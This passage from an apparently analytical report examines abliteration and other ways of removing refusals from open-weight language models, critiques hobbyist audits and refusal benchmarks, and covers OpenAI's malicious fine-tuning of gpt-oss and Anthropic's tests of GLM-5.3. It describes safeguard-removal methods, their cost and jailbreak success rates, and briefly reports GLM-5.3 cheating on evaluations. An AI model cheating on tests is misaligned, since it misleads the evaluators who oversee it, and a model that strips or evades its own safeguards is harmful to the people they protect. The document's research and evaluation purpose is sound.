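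Chance accounts for some of these differences. The program's search is partly random, so Young repeated all ten runs on the small pair with a different random seed. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points, and by 25.2 in one case. The newer method's increase of 14.2 points in that pair fell to zero. If the larger models vary as much, a difference between two single runs has to exceed about 26 points to be distinguishable from chance, and only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the four main pairs did. Under another reasonable assumption about the variation, only OLMo's average increase after the older methods was distinguishable from chance, out of all the average increases in the table.

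The results also depended on the choice of prompts. Of the 972 prompts, 772 came from four public test sets and 200 from a collection of requests for malicious code that Young had helped to compile. After modification with the older methods, the later model in the Gemma pair had a refusal rate 49.3 points higher than the earlier model's on the code requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public sets. The small overall increase in the table is an average of these opposite results.

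The study has other limits. Young ran each method only once on each of the larger models, and his conclusions about the newer method are based on those single runs. The later releases also differ from the earlier ones in size and design, so better safety training isn't the only possible explanation for a difference between them. He turned the models' reasoning off and took one reply per prompt. The developer of WildGuard also made the OLMo models and trained them on about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's data. With the second judge, which comes from a different company, the OLMo increase was 32.3 points, so this overlap probably didn't change the result much.

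"Harder" here also means only that more refusals remained after a fixed amount of searching. Four of the eight public models Young tested refused less than his own best version of the same original, and their average scores on the ability tests stayed within a point of the original's. A model that seems resistant in a short search may be easy to modify with a longer one.

For readers of model cards, the random variation may matter more than the answer to Weidmann's claim. Two modifiers can run the same program on the same original model and get quite different refusal counts. Young cites a user's report that the same version of an edit left 52 refusals on one machine and 11 on another. Some of his own finished models gained or lost five to nine refusals out of 100 when he rebuilt them on a different graphics processor. A count is therefore more useful if the modifier ran the test on the uploaded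 file.

### Who first knew that keyword counts mislead

Academic researchers were the first to publish evidence that keyword matching is an unreliable way to count refusals. In June 2024, *SORRY-Bench* compared keyword matching with human labels and found poor agreement. The best-known warning from modifiers came more than a year later, in a report attached to a proposed change to the program Weidmann released in late 2025. In that report, keyword matching counted 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts, while an LLM judge counted more than 33. Some modifiers had probably noticed the problem earlier, when a supposedly uncensored model gave them evasive answers, but no earlier public measurement is well known.

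The modifiers' report added evidence from an edited model. Other researchers had found gaps of at most 5.5 points between keyword matching and GPT-4's judgements, but they had tested only six unmodified models. The larger gap in the report is not typical, since Young found no general undercount across 42 edited models. He also describes the report as unreviewed, and the report relied on a judge whose labels nobody had checked against people's.

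The academic finding was public well before Weidmann's program came out, yet the program counted refusals by matching phrases. Speed is a good reason to do that during a search. But the same count then goes on the model card as the result, and speed doesn't justify that when a judge could check 100 replies for about 25 cents.

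## Hobbyist audits of other people's modified models

The test results on a model card usually come from the person who made the model. A few hobbyists check other people's models by running many versions of one original through the same tests. Some of the most detailed audits come from Abliterlitics, a free toolkit for comparing abliterated models with their originals. Its author publishes under the toolkit's name and runs the tests on a single gaming graphics card.

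### Twelve versions of one model

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, published in August 2026, covers twelve modified versions of an open-weight Google model with about 12 billion weights. Ten are abliterated, and the other two are adapters, small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when loaded alongside it.

The auditor first compared the files. The model stores its weights in 666 blocks, and the abliterated versions changed between 12 and 620 of them. The auditor then measured first-token KL divergence on 100 harmless prompts and ran 13 benchmark tasks. Finally, the auditor sent every model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and had the language model GLM-5.2 judge from the reasoning and the reply whether the tested model had complied.

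The number of blocks changed was a poor guide to an edit's effects. The version with 12 changed blocks had the second-highest KL divergence, 0.84, and lost 14.3 points on TruthfulQA. Another version, with 329 changed blocks, had a divergence of 0.24 and lost 5.1 points.

KL divergence predicted damage better at the extremes. The three versions above 0.5 lost between 5.6 and 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, while the four below 0.1 lost at most 2.0. Young found no such relationship, but most of his models had divergences within 0.1, where this audit also found little damage. The averages also hid wide variation between prompts. For the version with a mean divergence of 0.84, the median was only 0.084, so half of the prompts contributed at least 95% of the total.

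The KL figures on different model cards are hard to compare. Abliterlitics' earlier audit, *Gemma 4 E4B*, measured 23 versions of a smaller Gemma model and compared ten of the results with the cards. Eight cards gave figures roughly three to six times higher than the audit's, mainly because the models' makers had used different prompts. Another card's figure was 89 times lower than the audit's.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

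The most useful measure in the 12B audit separates wrong answers from unfinished ones. Gemma 4 12B reasons at length before it answers. If it reaches the length limit while still reasoning, it gives no answer, and a benchmark normally counts that as a mistake. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, one abliterated version scored 15 points less than the original:

| | Original | Abliterated version |
|---|---|---|
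| Problems | 1,319 | 1,319 |
| Unfinished | 100 | 317 |
| Finished | 1,219 | 1,002 |
| Right | 1,081 | 882 |
| Score on all problems | 82.0% | 66.9% |
| Score on finished problems | 88.7% | 88.0% |

A model's score on all problems is the share it finished multiplied by its accuracy on the finished ones. This gives 0.924 × 0.887 = 0.820 for the original and 0.760 × 0.880 = 0.669 for the abliterated version, which got 199 fewer problems right. If the abliterated version had matched the original's accuracy on the problems it finished, it would have got about 889 right instead of 882. Unfinished reasoning therefore accounts for about 192 of the 199, and arithmetic mistakes for about seven.

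Three other versions had the same trouble. The worst left 504 problems unfinished and scored 53.1% overall, but 86.0% on the problems it finished. The remaining eight left between 91 and 114 unfinished, about as many as the original. The four edits had mostly damaged the model's ability to stop, though someone who saw only the overall scores would have concluded that they had damaged its arithmetic.

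Researchers had already studied this failure in ordinary models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a reply as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times. Every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures. They suggest that a model that hasn't learned a difficult next step gives too much probability to an easy one, such as restating a known fact, and keeps choosing it. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that loops usually begin when a model gets stuck, and that each repetition makes the next more likely. An edit that slightly blurs the differences between a model's options could plausibly make both problems worse, though neither group tested abliterated models.

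This research also suggests a weakness in the audit's measure. Pipis and colleagues found that one small model looped on 51% of hard competition problems but only 13% of easy ones. If the abliterated version mostly failed to finish hard problems, the ones it finished were easier than those the original finished, and it should have scored higher on them. Suppose the original finished the same 1,002 problems as the abliterated version, plus 217 others, and got 70% of the others right. It would have scored 92.7% on the shared 1,002, and the abliterated version's 88.0% would be a real loss of almost five points.

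*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that on hard problems, one small model either finished within 2,000 tokens and was right 88% of the time, or ran on for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and was almost never right. Failing to finish may therefore be a sign that the model could not solve the problem, so the auditor goes too far in calling accuracy on finished problems "the true capability metric". Comparing the two models only on problems that both finished would be fairer, and the auditor already has the data.

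Unfinished replies also complicate the HarmBench results. One version gave no final answer to 80 of the 400 requests, but the judge counted only 41 of its replies as refusals. The judge must therefore have counted at least 39 unfinished replies as compliance, based on their reasoning alone. That is defensible, since anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, but it means the same kind of failure counted against a model in one test and not in the other.

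### A claim declared "refuted"

A Reddit user had complained that models made with Weidmann's program and related programs were "socially lobotomized", meaning they understood social situations less well. The auditor tested this by sorting benchmarks into two groups. The academic group contained MMLU-Pro, the BBH reasoning tasks, graduate-level science questions and long puzzles. The everyday group contained three tests of common sense and one of school science. Most of the badly damaged versions had scores that fell several times more in the academic group than in the everyday group, and the auditor declared the claim refuted.

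The grouping does not support this conclusion. The auditor describes Snarks, which asks a model to spot sarcasm, as the most socially loaded task in the audit. But Snarks is part of BBH, so any loss on it counted as academic damage. The everyday group had little to do with social understanding, since it included school science and questions about how physical objects behave.

One version from the family that the Reddit user complained about lost 16.9 points on Snarks. The auditor calls this the "one real social hit", although another version, made by a different method, lost 24.7. Snarks has only 178 questions, so small changes mean little, but these are not small. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about

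√(0.798 × 0.202 / 178 + 0.629 × 0.371 / 178) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points, which makes the 16.9-point loss about 3.6 standard errors. A third version's loss of 6.2 points could easily be chance. The results don't show that the whole family has a social problem, because several of its members scored within a point of the original. They do show that one member got much worse at recognising sarcasm, and a fair summary would have said that the complaint was too broad.

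The summary table and the text below it also contain errors. One row is labeled "everyday gained" even though the version's average score on everyday tasks fell by 0.95 points. According to the text, every "meaningfully-damaged" version lost 3.8 to 5.5 times more on academic tasks than on everyday ones. That range includes a version that lost 1.51 points on academic tasks but leaves out one that lost 1.48, whose ratio was only 1.6. The omitted version is the one that lost 16.9 points on Snarks.

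Elsewhere, the auditor writes that one adapter lost no more than 1.8 points on any benchmark, but the results list a 3.6-point loss on TruthfulQA. The auditor also gives the number of HarmBench replies the judge read as 5,200 in one place and 6,000 in another.

A reviewer could have caught all of these problems in an hour. Reviewers would also have asked for error bars. The typical author checklist in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) includes a question about whether the results behind a paper's main claims come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, and the audit has none of these. It states that keyword matching miscounts and the judge does not, but it doesn't compare the judge with human readers. Formal review can miss problems too. ICLR accepted the min-p paper with a third of its human ratings missing.

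The maker of the two adapters wrote a response to the audit, which the auditor published in full. The auditor posted a revised version of the audit eight days after the first, made further corrections three days later, and invites readers to report mistakes.

### An accidental repeat run

The earlier audit includes an accidental test of how repeatable its results are. Two of its 23 models turned out to have identical weights, because one publisher had uploaded a copy of another's work. Their HarmBench results differed by three replies out of 400, and their GSM8K scores by six problems out of 1,319.

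Identical weights cannot differ in safety, so the auditor was wrong to interpret the first difference as "different safety at the refusal threshold". Even at a temperature of zero, small rounding differences can make a model choose a different token and change the rest of the reply, and the judge may label similar replies differently. The pair therefore gives a rough minimum for the noise in the audit's scores, and half-point differences between other models are not evidence of a real difference.

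The auditor also concluded that abliteration can improve a model's mathematics, because 15 of the 23 models (16 in the results table) beat the original on GSM8K. The largest gain was two points and most were around one, which is about the size of the chance error in a single score. The gains may still reflect a real effect, since so many models improved and most had similar edits. But the auditor's explanation, that abliteration shortens the model's reasoning, doesn't fit the listed reply lengths well, because half of the 16 models wrote longer replies than the original, including the one with the highest score.

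Much of the auditor's work went into finding mistakes before publication. In the earlier audit, 108 of the original model's 400 HarmBench replies initially came back empty because of connection failures that produced no error message. Out-of-date files made one set of KL figures about 600 times too high. Repeating work after mistakes and a crash took 36 of the 77 hours of computing. The auditor lists these failures on the same page as the results, which few papers do.

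The repair to the multiple-choice tests may be incomplete. The auditor noticed the fault because the original model scored 39% on HellaSwag instead of the expected score of about 79%. In the final table, that model scores 57.9%, which is still far below the expected score, a gap a reviewer would have questioned.

### The drop in truthfulness

All twelve versions of the larger Gemma model lost between 1.6 and 17.2 points on TruthfulQA, and all 23 versions of the smaller one also lost points. Academic researchers had reported this effect two years earlier in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They suppressed refusals in 13 chat models and ran six benchmarks before and after. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. On the other benchmarks the average loss was below one point, and most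 of the differences were indistinguishable from noise.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a one-point drop in a single model could easily be luck. But if every score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 scores would fall only about once in 8,000 tries. Arditi and colleagues credit *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) with reporting such a drop earlier, after fine-tuning had removed refusals.

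Another hobbyist later tested how much abliteration had degraded a popular copy of Qwen3.5-27B, which people had downloaded about 216,000 times, and described the result in a forum post. The abliterated model scored 83.78% on MMLU, 0.66 points below the original's 84.44%. With about 14,000 questions, that difference is roughly one and a half standard errors and may be noise. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 5.75 points when measured by how often the model rates the correct answer highest, and by 6.87 points when measured by the total probability it gives to all the true answers. The first loss amounts to 47 questions and is unlikely to be chance.

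*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports nearly the same pattern for a model meant to help courts with material that chatbots often decline to handle. Abliteration lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points and its scores on MMLU and two other benchmarks by at most one point. The model then refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

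Removing refusals may make a model less truthful because refusing a request and correcting a user are both ways of not going along with what the user wants, so an edit aimed at one may weaken the other. The hobbyist who tested Qwen gave a similar explanation, that abliteration makes a model more agreeable and more inclined to give the popular answer. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which models often refuse. When given its question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama 3 began by rejecting the premise. The edited version conceded that there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth.

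Careless editing explains part of the loss. The maker of the Qwen copy describes the method as crude, and the hobbyist proposed repeating the test with a cleaner edit. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) had already reported such a comparison on seven models. The standard edit lowered their TruthfulQA scores by 5.6 points on average. An edit designed to leave harmless replies alone lowered them by 3.1 points, and the loss was smaller on every model. More than half of the average loss therefore remained even with the more careful edit.

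Researchers disagree about how closely refusal and truthfulness are connected inside a model. Arditi's group described one mechanism for refusal, but Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or needed more information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looked for signals that predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. These were mostly separate from the refusal signals in a small Llama model but harder to tell apart from them in a Qwen model, so the amount of overlap may depend on the model. The study used ordinary factual questions, and a model may handle popular misconceptions differently.

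*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training models on human preferences lowered their TruthfulQA accuracy by about a quarter on average, so the drop after abliteration can't be assumed to be a simple loss of truthfulness gained from safety training. Some of the drop may also have little to do with refusals, since four of the 23 models in the earlier Gemma audit were not abliterated and still lost between 0.7 and 3.3 points.

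The overlap between correcting and refusing seems the best explanation for the losses that remain after a careful edit. TruthfulQA sorts its questions into 38 categories, so this is simple to test. If the explanation is right, the losses should be concentrated in questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, and questions about harmless kitchen myths should be hardly affected. Either way, an abliterated model may be more willing to accept a false claim in a question, and its MMLU score will not show that.

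### How the audits compare with academic work

The audits use samples as large as those in most papers, and larger than those in some. The 12B audit used 400 requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which appeared in the same month, sent 20 harmful requests to each of 14 models, but only as a secondary check, because its main subject was a way to detect modifications from a model's internal activity. Arditi and colleagues used only 100 requests in their main test. At a compliance rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 18 points with 20 requests and four points with 400.

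The audits include too few repeat runs. For the 12B audit, the auditor repeated the multiple-choice tests for the two adapters, and the scores moved by at most 0.51 points. A second HarmBench run of one adapter, in a different reasoning mode, gave the same result on 96.5% of the 400 requests, so about 14 changed. The auditor treats this as confirmation of the results, and it does support the large differences. But the ten abliterated versions had only one full run each, and the audit ranks them on differences of a few replies, which may be due to chance.

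The auditor publishes the toolkit's code and the models' outputs so others can recheck the judge's decisions. The better academic papers do the same and report uncertainty. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) includes every transcript, verdict and setting, along with the scripts that calculate its error ranges. It also uses hobbyists' abliterated models from Hugging Face as examples that a good safety test should be able to identify as unsafe. Young published the results and settings of his earlier comparison of abliteration methods too.

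The audits are also fast. The 12B audit took three and a half weeks and about 165 hours on one graphics card, and it tested versions of a current model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification* came out in August 2026 but included modified versions of models from 2024, which many hobbyists had stopped using by then.

The auditor chose popular and recent versions, so the tests cover what people download, with some exceptions. Several of the twelve would not load until the auditor repaired their accompanying files. The maker of the two adapters had also published them combined with the original model, but in a format that rounded away most of the changes. The auditor tested the separate adapters, so those results don't describe the combined files.

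The best argument for auditing popular models is one of the 23 models in the earlier audit. It had 796,331 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next most downloaded. (The auditor puts the ratio at 36, perhaps leaving out the second model because it wasn't abliterated.) The most downloaded model had lost 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 14.4 on following instructions and 20.9 on GSM8K. The auditor calls it the most broken of the set. Another model did worse on each of those three tests, but the most downloaded one had the highest KL divergence. The auditor attributes the model's popularity to its maker's online following and to the story that an AI agent had built it without help.

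## How OpenAI and Anthropic tested open models without their safeguards

Before releasing a model, a lab can remove its refusals and measure what it can then do, which is much the same experiment hobbyists run after someone publishes a modified model. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of a competitor's open model, GLM-5.3, that included a version without its safeguards.

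### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

Labs releasing open models had usually estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, but a determined attacker would modify the model first. They cite academic attacks, including *Shadow Alignment* (2023), and three uncensored versions of DeepSeek models that outsiders had already published, one of them an abliterated model on Hugging Face.

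The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, data on harmful tasks and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker and fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

It had two parts. In the first, the team trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on general benchmarks held up. In the second, the team tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, the two areas where they thought extra training might matter most.

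Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had rated below High. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too.

### What the modified gpt-oss could do

Training improved the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than a version of o3 that did not refuse on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and lower on the other three.

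SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The claim in the paper's abstract that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 is a little stronger than these results support.

Extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. The team trained the model on 264 competition-style security puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, neither model completed a single task without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but on a live system the failures would probably attract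 attention.

The released gpt-oss never refused any of the hacking tests, so it had no refusals there to remove. In biology, where OpenAI had trained it to refuse, removing refusals made a large difference. Removing a model's refusals can reveal abilities it already has, but it doesn't give the model new ones.

### A relative standard

Because OpenAI could not withdraw the weights of gpt-oss once they were released, it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much the model would add to what people could already do with other open models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

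The team did not give the rival models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba the extra training or the tools that gpt-oss received, although it did work around their refusals. With equal treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less beyond them. The uneven treatment therefore made the test stricter for OpenAI.

A more serious objection is that a relative standard can let small increases in risk add up. If each new open model beats the best existing one by two points on a test of dangerous knowledge, every release looks harmless by comparison, but after ten releases the best open model scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

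The team may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. It reported that its training sets were small, its tools were basic, and it did not try putting back the dangerous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Tools have improved since 2025, and anyone can combine newer ones with the same weights, which a test before release can't measure. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself and made the decision that depended on them, though it took advice from SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang.

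### What modifiers did instead

OpenAI correctly expected outsiders to remove gpt-oss's refusals, but it had planned for an attacker with much more money. Young notes that abliteration takes a single graphics card. Weidmann tried his newer method on the smaller gpt-oss model and reported that it worked better than older methods. His evidence comes from a proposed change to his own program, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison independently.

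The million-dollar budget was mainly for making the model better at biology and hacking, which a hobbyist who wants fewer refusals has no reason to attempt. It is fairer to compare hobbyists' models with OpenAI's other version, which had only lost its refusals. That version kept its general abilities, while abliterated models often lose some of theirs, so it is a reasonable upper limit for what a hobbyist's gpt-oss could do with the same tools.

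The study left out how easily a modified model spreads. A model that an attacker secretly spends a million dollars modifying might get the same benchmark scores as one that a modifier uploads for anyone to use. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors their scores don't measure. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, though many are copies.

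### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, the Chinese company whose GLM-5.2 had helped Hugging Face analyse the break-in of July 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software. That leniency may partly explain why it was useful to the defenders.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the training worked better than the company intended, and the model also became better at exploiting flaws, with a score more than double its predecessor's. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation, then released them.

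Anthropic's results appeared on 29 September in a post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets this beside the 56 successes of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about

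√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points, while the difference itself is only 1.5 points. The test therefore can't distinguish the two models. On 100 harder tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 had succeeded in none.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards separately. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker reports that in another set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200, roughly a thousandth of the budget that OpenAI had imagined.

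The 100% figure measures only whether the model answered, not whether its answers would work. Removing the safeguards also changed less than that figure suggests, because a simple trick could already get past them most of the time.

The comparison with Claude is partly a comparison between open and closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a company that hosts its model can also detect misuse and control who has access. A lab that releases an open model can't do either for copies on other people's machines, even if it trained the model to refuse as firmly as Claude.

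### How far to trust a competitor

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. That is a reason to look for other evidence, and there is plenty about GLM-5.3's abilities. Z.ai itself reported that the model scored 84.5% on one security benchmark, beating leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI published an assessment twelve days before Anthropic's and rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at security work.

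Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found in October that GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Cheating could inflate a model's score on tests that use known flaws, since some of the solutions may be online. For this reason, OpenAI had blocked websites with solutions to its puzzles. Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, which makes looking up an answer less likely, though a model may still reproduce one from its training.

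Anthropic's findings about the safeguards have less independent support. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 point the same way, but they concern the earlier model.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. His point is a fair reply to predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai that investigators could use to identify the model.

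### Defences that assume tampering

Besides training gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of its training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had helped, the team removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount, and compared the two. The halving should have made gpt-oss weaker at biology than its general ability would suggest, but it didn't.

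This is consistent with the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, in which filtering out material on biological threats made models much harder to adapt for harmful use. Those researchers tried to remove a subject almost completely, whereas a model trained on half as much biology can still learn most of it. The comparison with o4-mini also couldn't show how effective OpenAI's filters for hazardous text were.

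Young reviews defences that academic researchers designed specifically against abliteration. In one experiment, training a model to withstand the edit cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Another team trained models to give longer refusals, which spread the signal for refusing over more of the reply. Abliteration then lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models. But abliteration still succeeded 79–98% of the time against defences built to resist fine-tuning. A lab would therefore have to defend against several methods at once, including ones that modifiers haven't invented yet.

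Another defence lets the edit stop the model from refusing, but most of the model's answers to hazardous questions are then false. Its card could report 0 refusals out of 100, making the edit look completely successful. The usual first-token KL divergence wouldn't reveal the problem either, because modifiers measure it on harmless prompts. Only a test that checks the answers, as the UGI leaderboard does, would reveal it. The defence could also harm honest users, since a security tester who relied on the false answers would be worse off than one who got a refusal.

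### What labs learned from modifiers

Labs and modifiers often did similar things, but that alone doesn't show that one learned from the other. In this table, "documented" means that a lab cited outsiders' work or publicly acted on it, and "plausible" means that the timing fits but the lab could have got the idea elsewhere.

| What labs did | Evidence of learning from outsiders | Grade |
|---|---|---|
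| OpenAI tested gpt-oss without its refusals | Its paper cites outsiders' uncensored models | Documented |
| Microsoft corrected faults in Phi-4 | It adopted fixes from Unsloth | Documented |
| xAI changed a model's system prompt | It asked SpeechMap for a retest | Documented |
| Meta extended context windows | It credits a forum member, but for concurrent work | Plausible |
| Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 without its safeguards | Uncensored models were common by then | Plausible |
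| Google and Cohere merged models | Academic papers had already described merging | Unsupported |
| OpenAI filtered training data | It reused filters made for a closed model | Unsupported |
| OpenAI and Z.ai chose their licences | Neither licence forbids removing refusals | Unsupported |

Academic papers had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning can remove refusals, so OpenAI's researchers didn't need to learn that from hobbyists. Outsiders' uncensored models showed that people would actually do this to popular models and give away the results, which the papers couldn't show. That is a good reason to expect that refusals will be removed. But two of the three examples OpenAI cites came from companies, including the search company Perplexity, so hobbyists weren't the only ones who showed this.

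Bug fixes are the simplest case. Unsloth, a small company whose fine-tuning software is popular with people who modify models, found mistakes in the files Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model. The mistakes affected how programs marked the end of a reply and laid out a conversation, which could make the model's results worse. Microsoft corrected its files in January 2025. The fixes were useful for quality but unrelated to refusals.

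OpenAI originally made the filters for GPT-4o, whose weights it never released, so they can't have been a response to people modifying gpt-oss. The licences are no better evidence of such a response. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 and Z.ai chose the MIT licence, both of which let people change a model and publish the result. A stricter licence might have given the companies grounds to demand that a site take a model down, but it would not have stopped anyone from editing a private copy.

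### Tests for help with terrorism

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 replies to requests for help with terrorism, and about a third gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. Each trial was a single request and reply, with no attempt to get round a refusal, so persistent users might get more help.

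Two of the models were modified versions that outsiders had published on mainstream sites. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Two models are too few to represent the thousands on Hugging Face, but these rates are close to Anthropic's result for GLM-5.3 and somewhat above the 80% average that Sokhansanj found.

The results also show why refusal counts can mislead for unmodified models. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of replies, they began by refusing or warning the user, then supplied the content. A program that searched for refusal phrases might have counted both as refusals, for a rate of 72%.

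The reason a user gave also made a large difference. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed they were for research. The refusal rates that labs and hobbyists publish therefore depend heavily on how the tester words the prompts.

Tech Against Terrorism wants labs to try removing the safeguards from their own models before release and to publish the results. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which Tech Against Terrorism overlooked when it said it knew of no major open-weight release tested this way. OpenAI removed the model's refusals with fine-tuning rather than abliteration, and reported that almost none were left.

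### Hugging Face's policy and its next owner

Hugging Face has to decide which modified models to keep. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models hosted there in July 2026 that were tagged as uncensored or abliterated, or with the name of Weidmann's program. The site's ban on models designed for hacking doesn't clearly cover them, because a missing safeguard doesn't prove what a model's maker intended. Weidmann's argument that removing safeguards just makes a model answer is consistent with this rule.

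In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that was marketed for cyberattacks and named for that purpose. In November, the site still hosted other edited models from the same maker. Visitors had to accept conditions before downloading one of them, for which the maker reported a refusal rate of 7.5%. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left others.

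A rule about purpose is hard to enforce because the main evidence of purpose is the modifier's own description. Someone whose model is removed can upload the same file under a blander name. The Open LLM Leaderboard had this problem in 2024, when some modifiers stopped describing how they had made their models after Hugging Face began hiding merges. The rule also doesn't address a model like the original GLM-5.3, which would often help with attacks before anyone had edited it. Arditi describes himself as torn about abliterated models, which seems reasonable because the same file can help both a security tester and a criminal.

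Nvidia may soon make these decisions. Under the agreement announced on 3 September, Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's shareholders $11.9 billion and provide another $1 billion in shares to keep its employees, according to ABC7's *Nvidia is buying AI startup that was hacked by OpenAI models* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face was still independent when it removed the model in October. A year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to stay independent. Delangue told CNBC that he had changed his mind because open-source AI was at a turning point and needed more resources.

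Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the site open. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do so, because it has published more than 500 open models there and sells the graphics cards many people use to run and modify open models. But it also depends on governments that are increasingly worried about what open models can do, and it has not announced how it will treat uncensored models.
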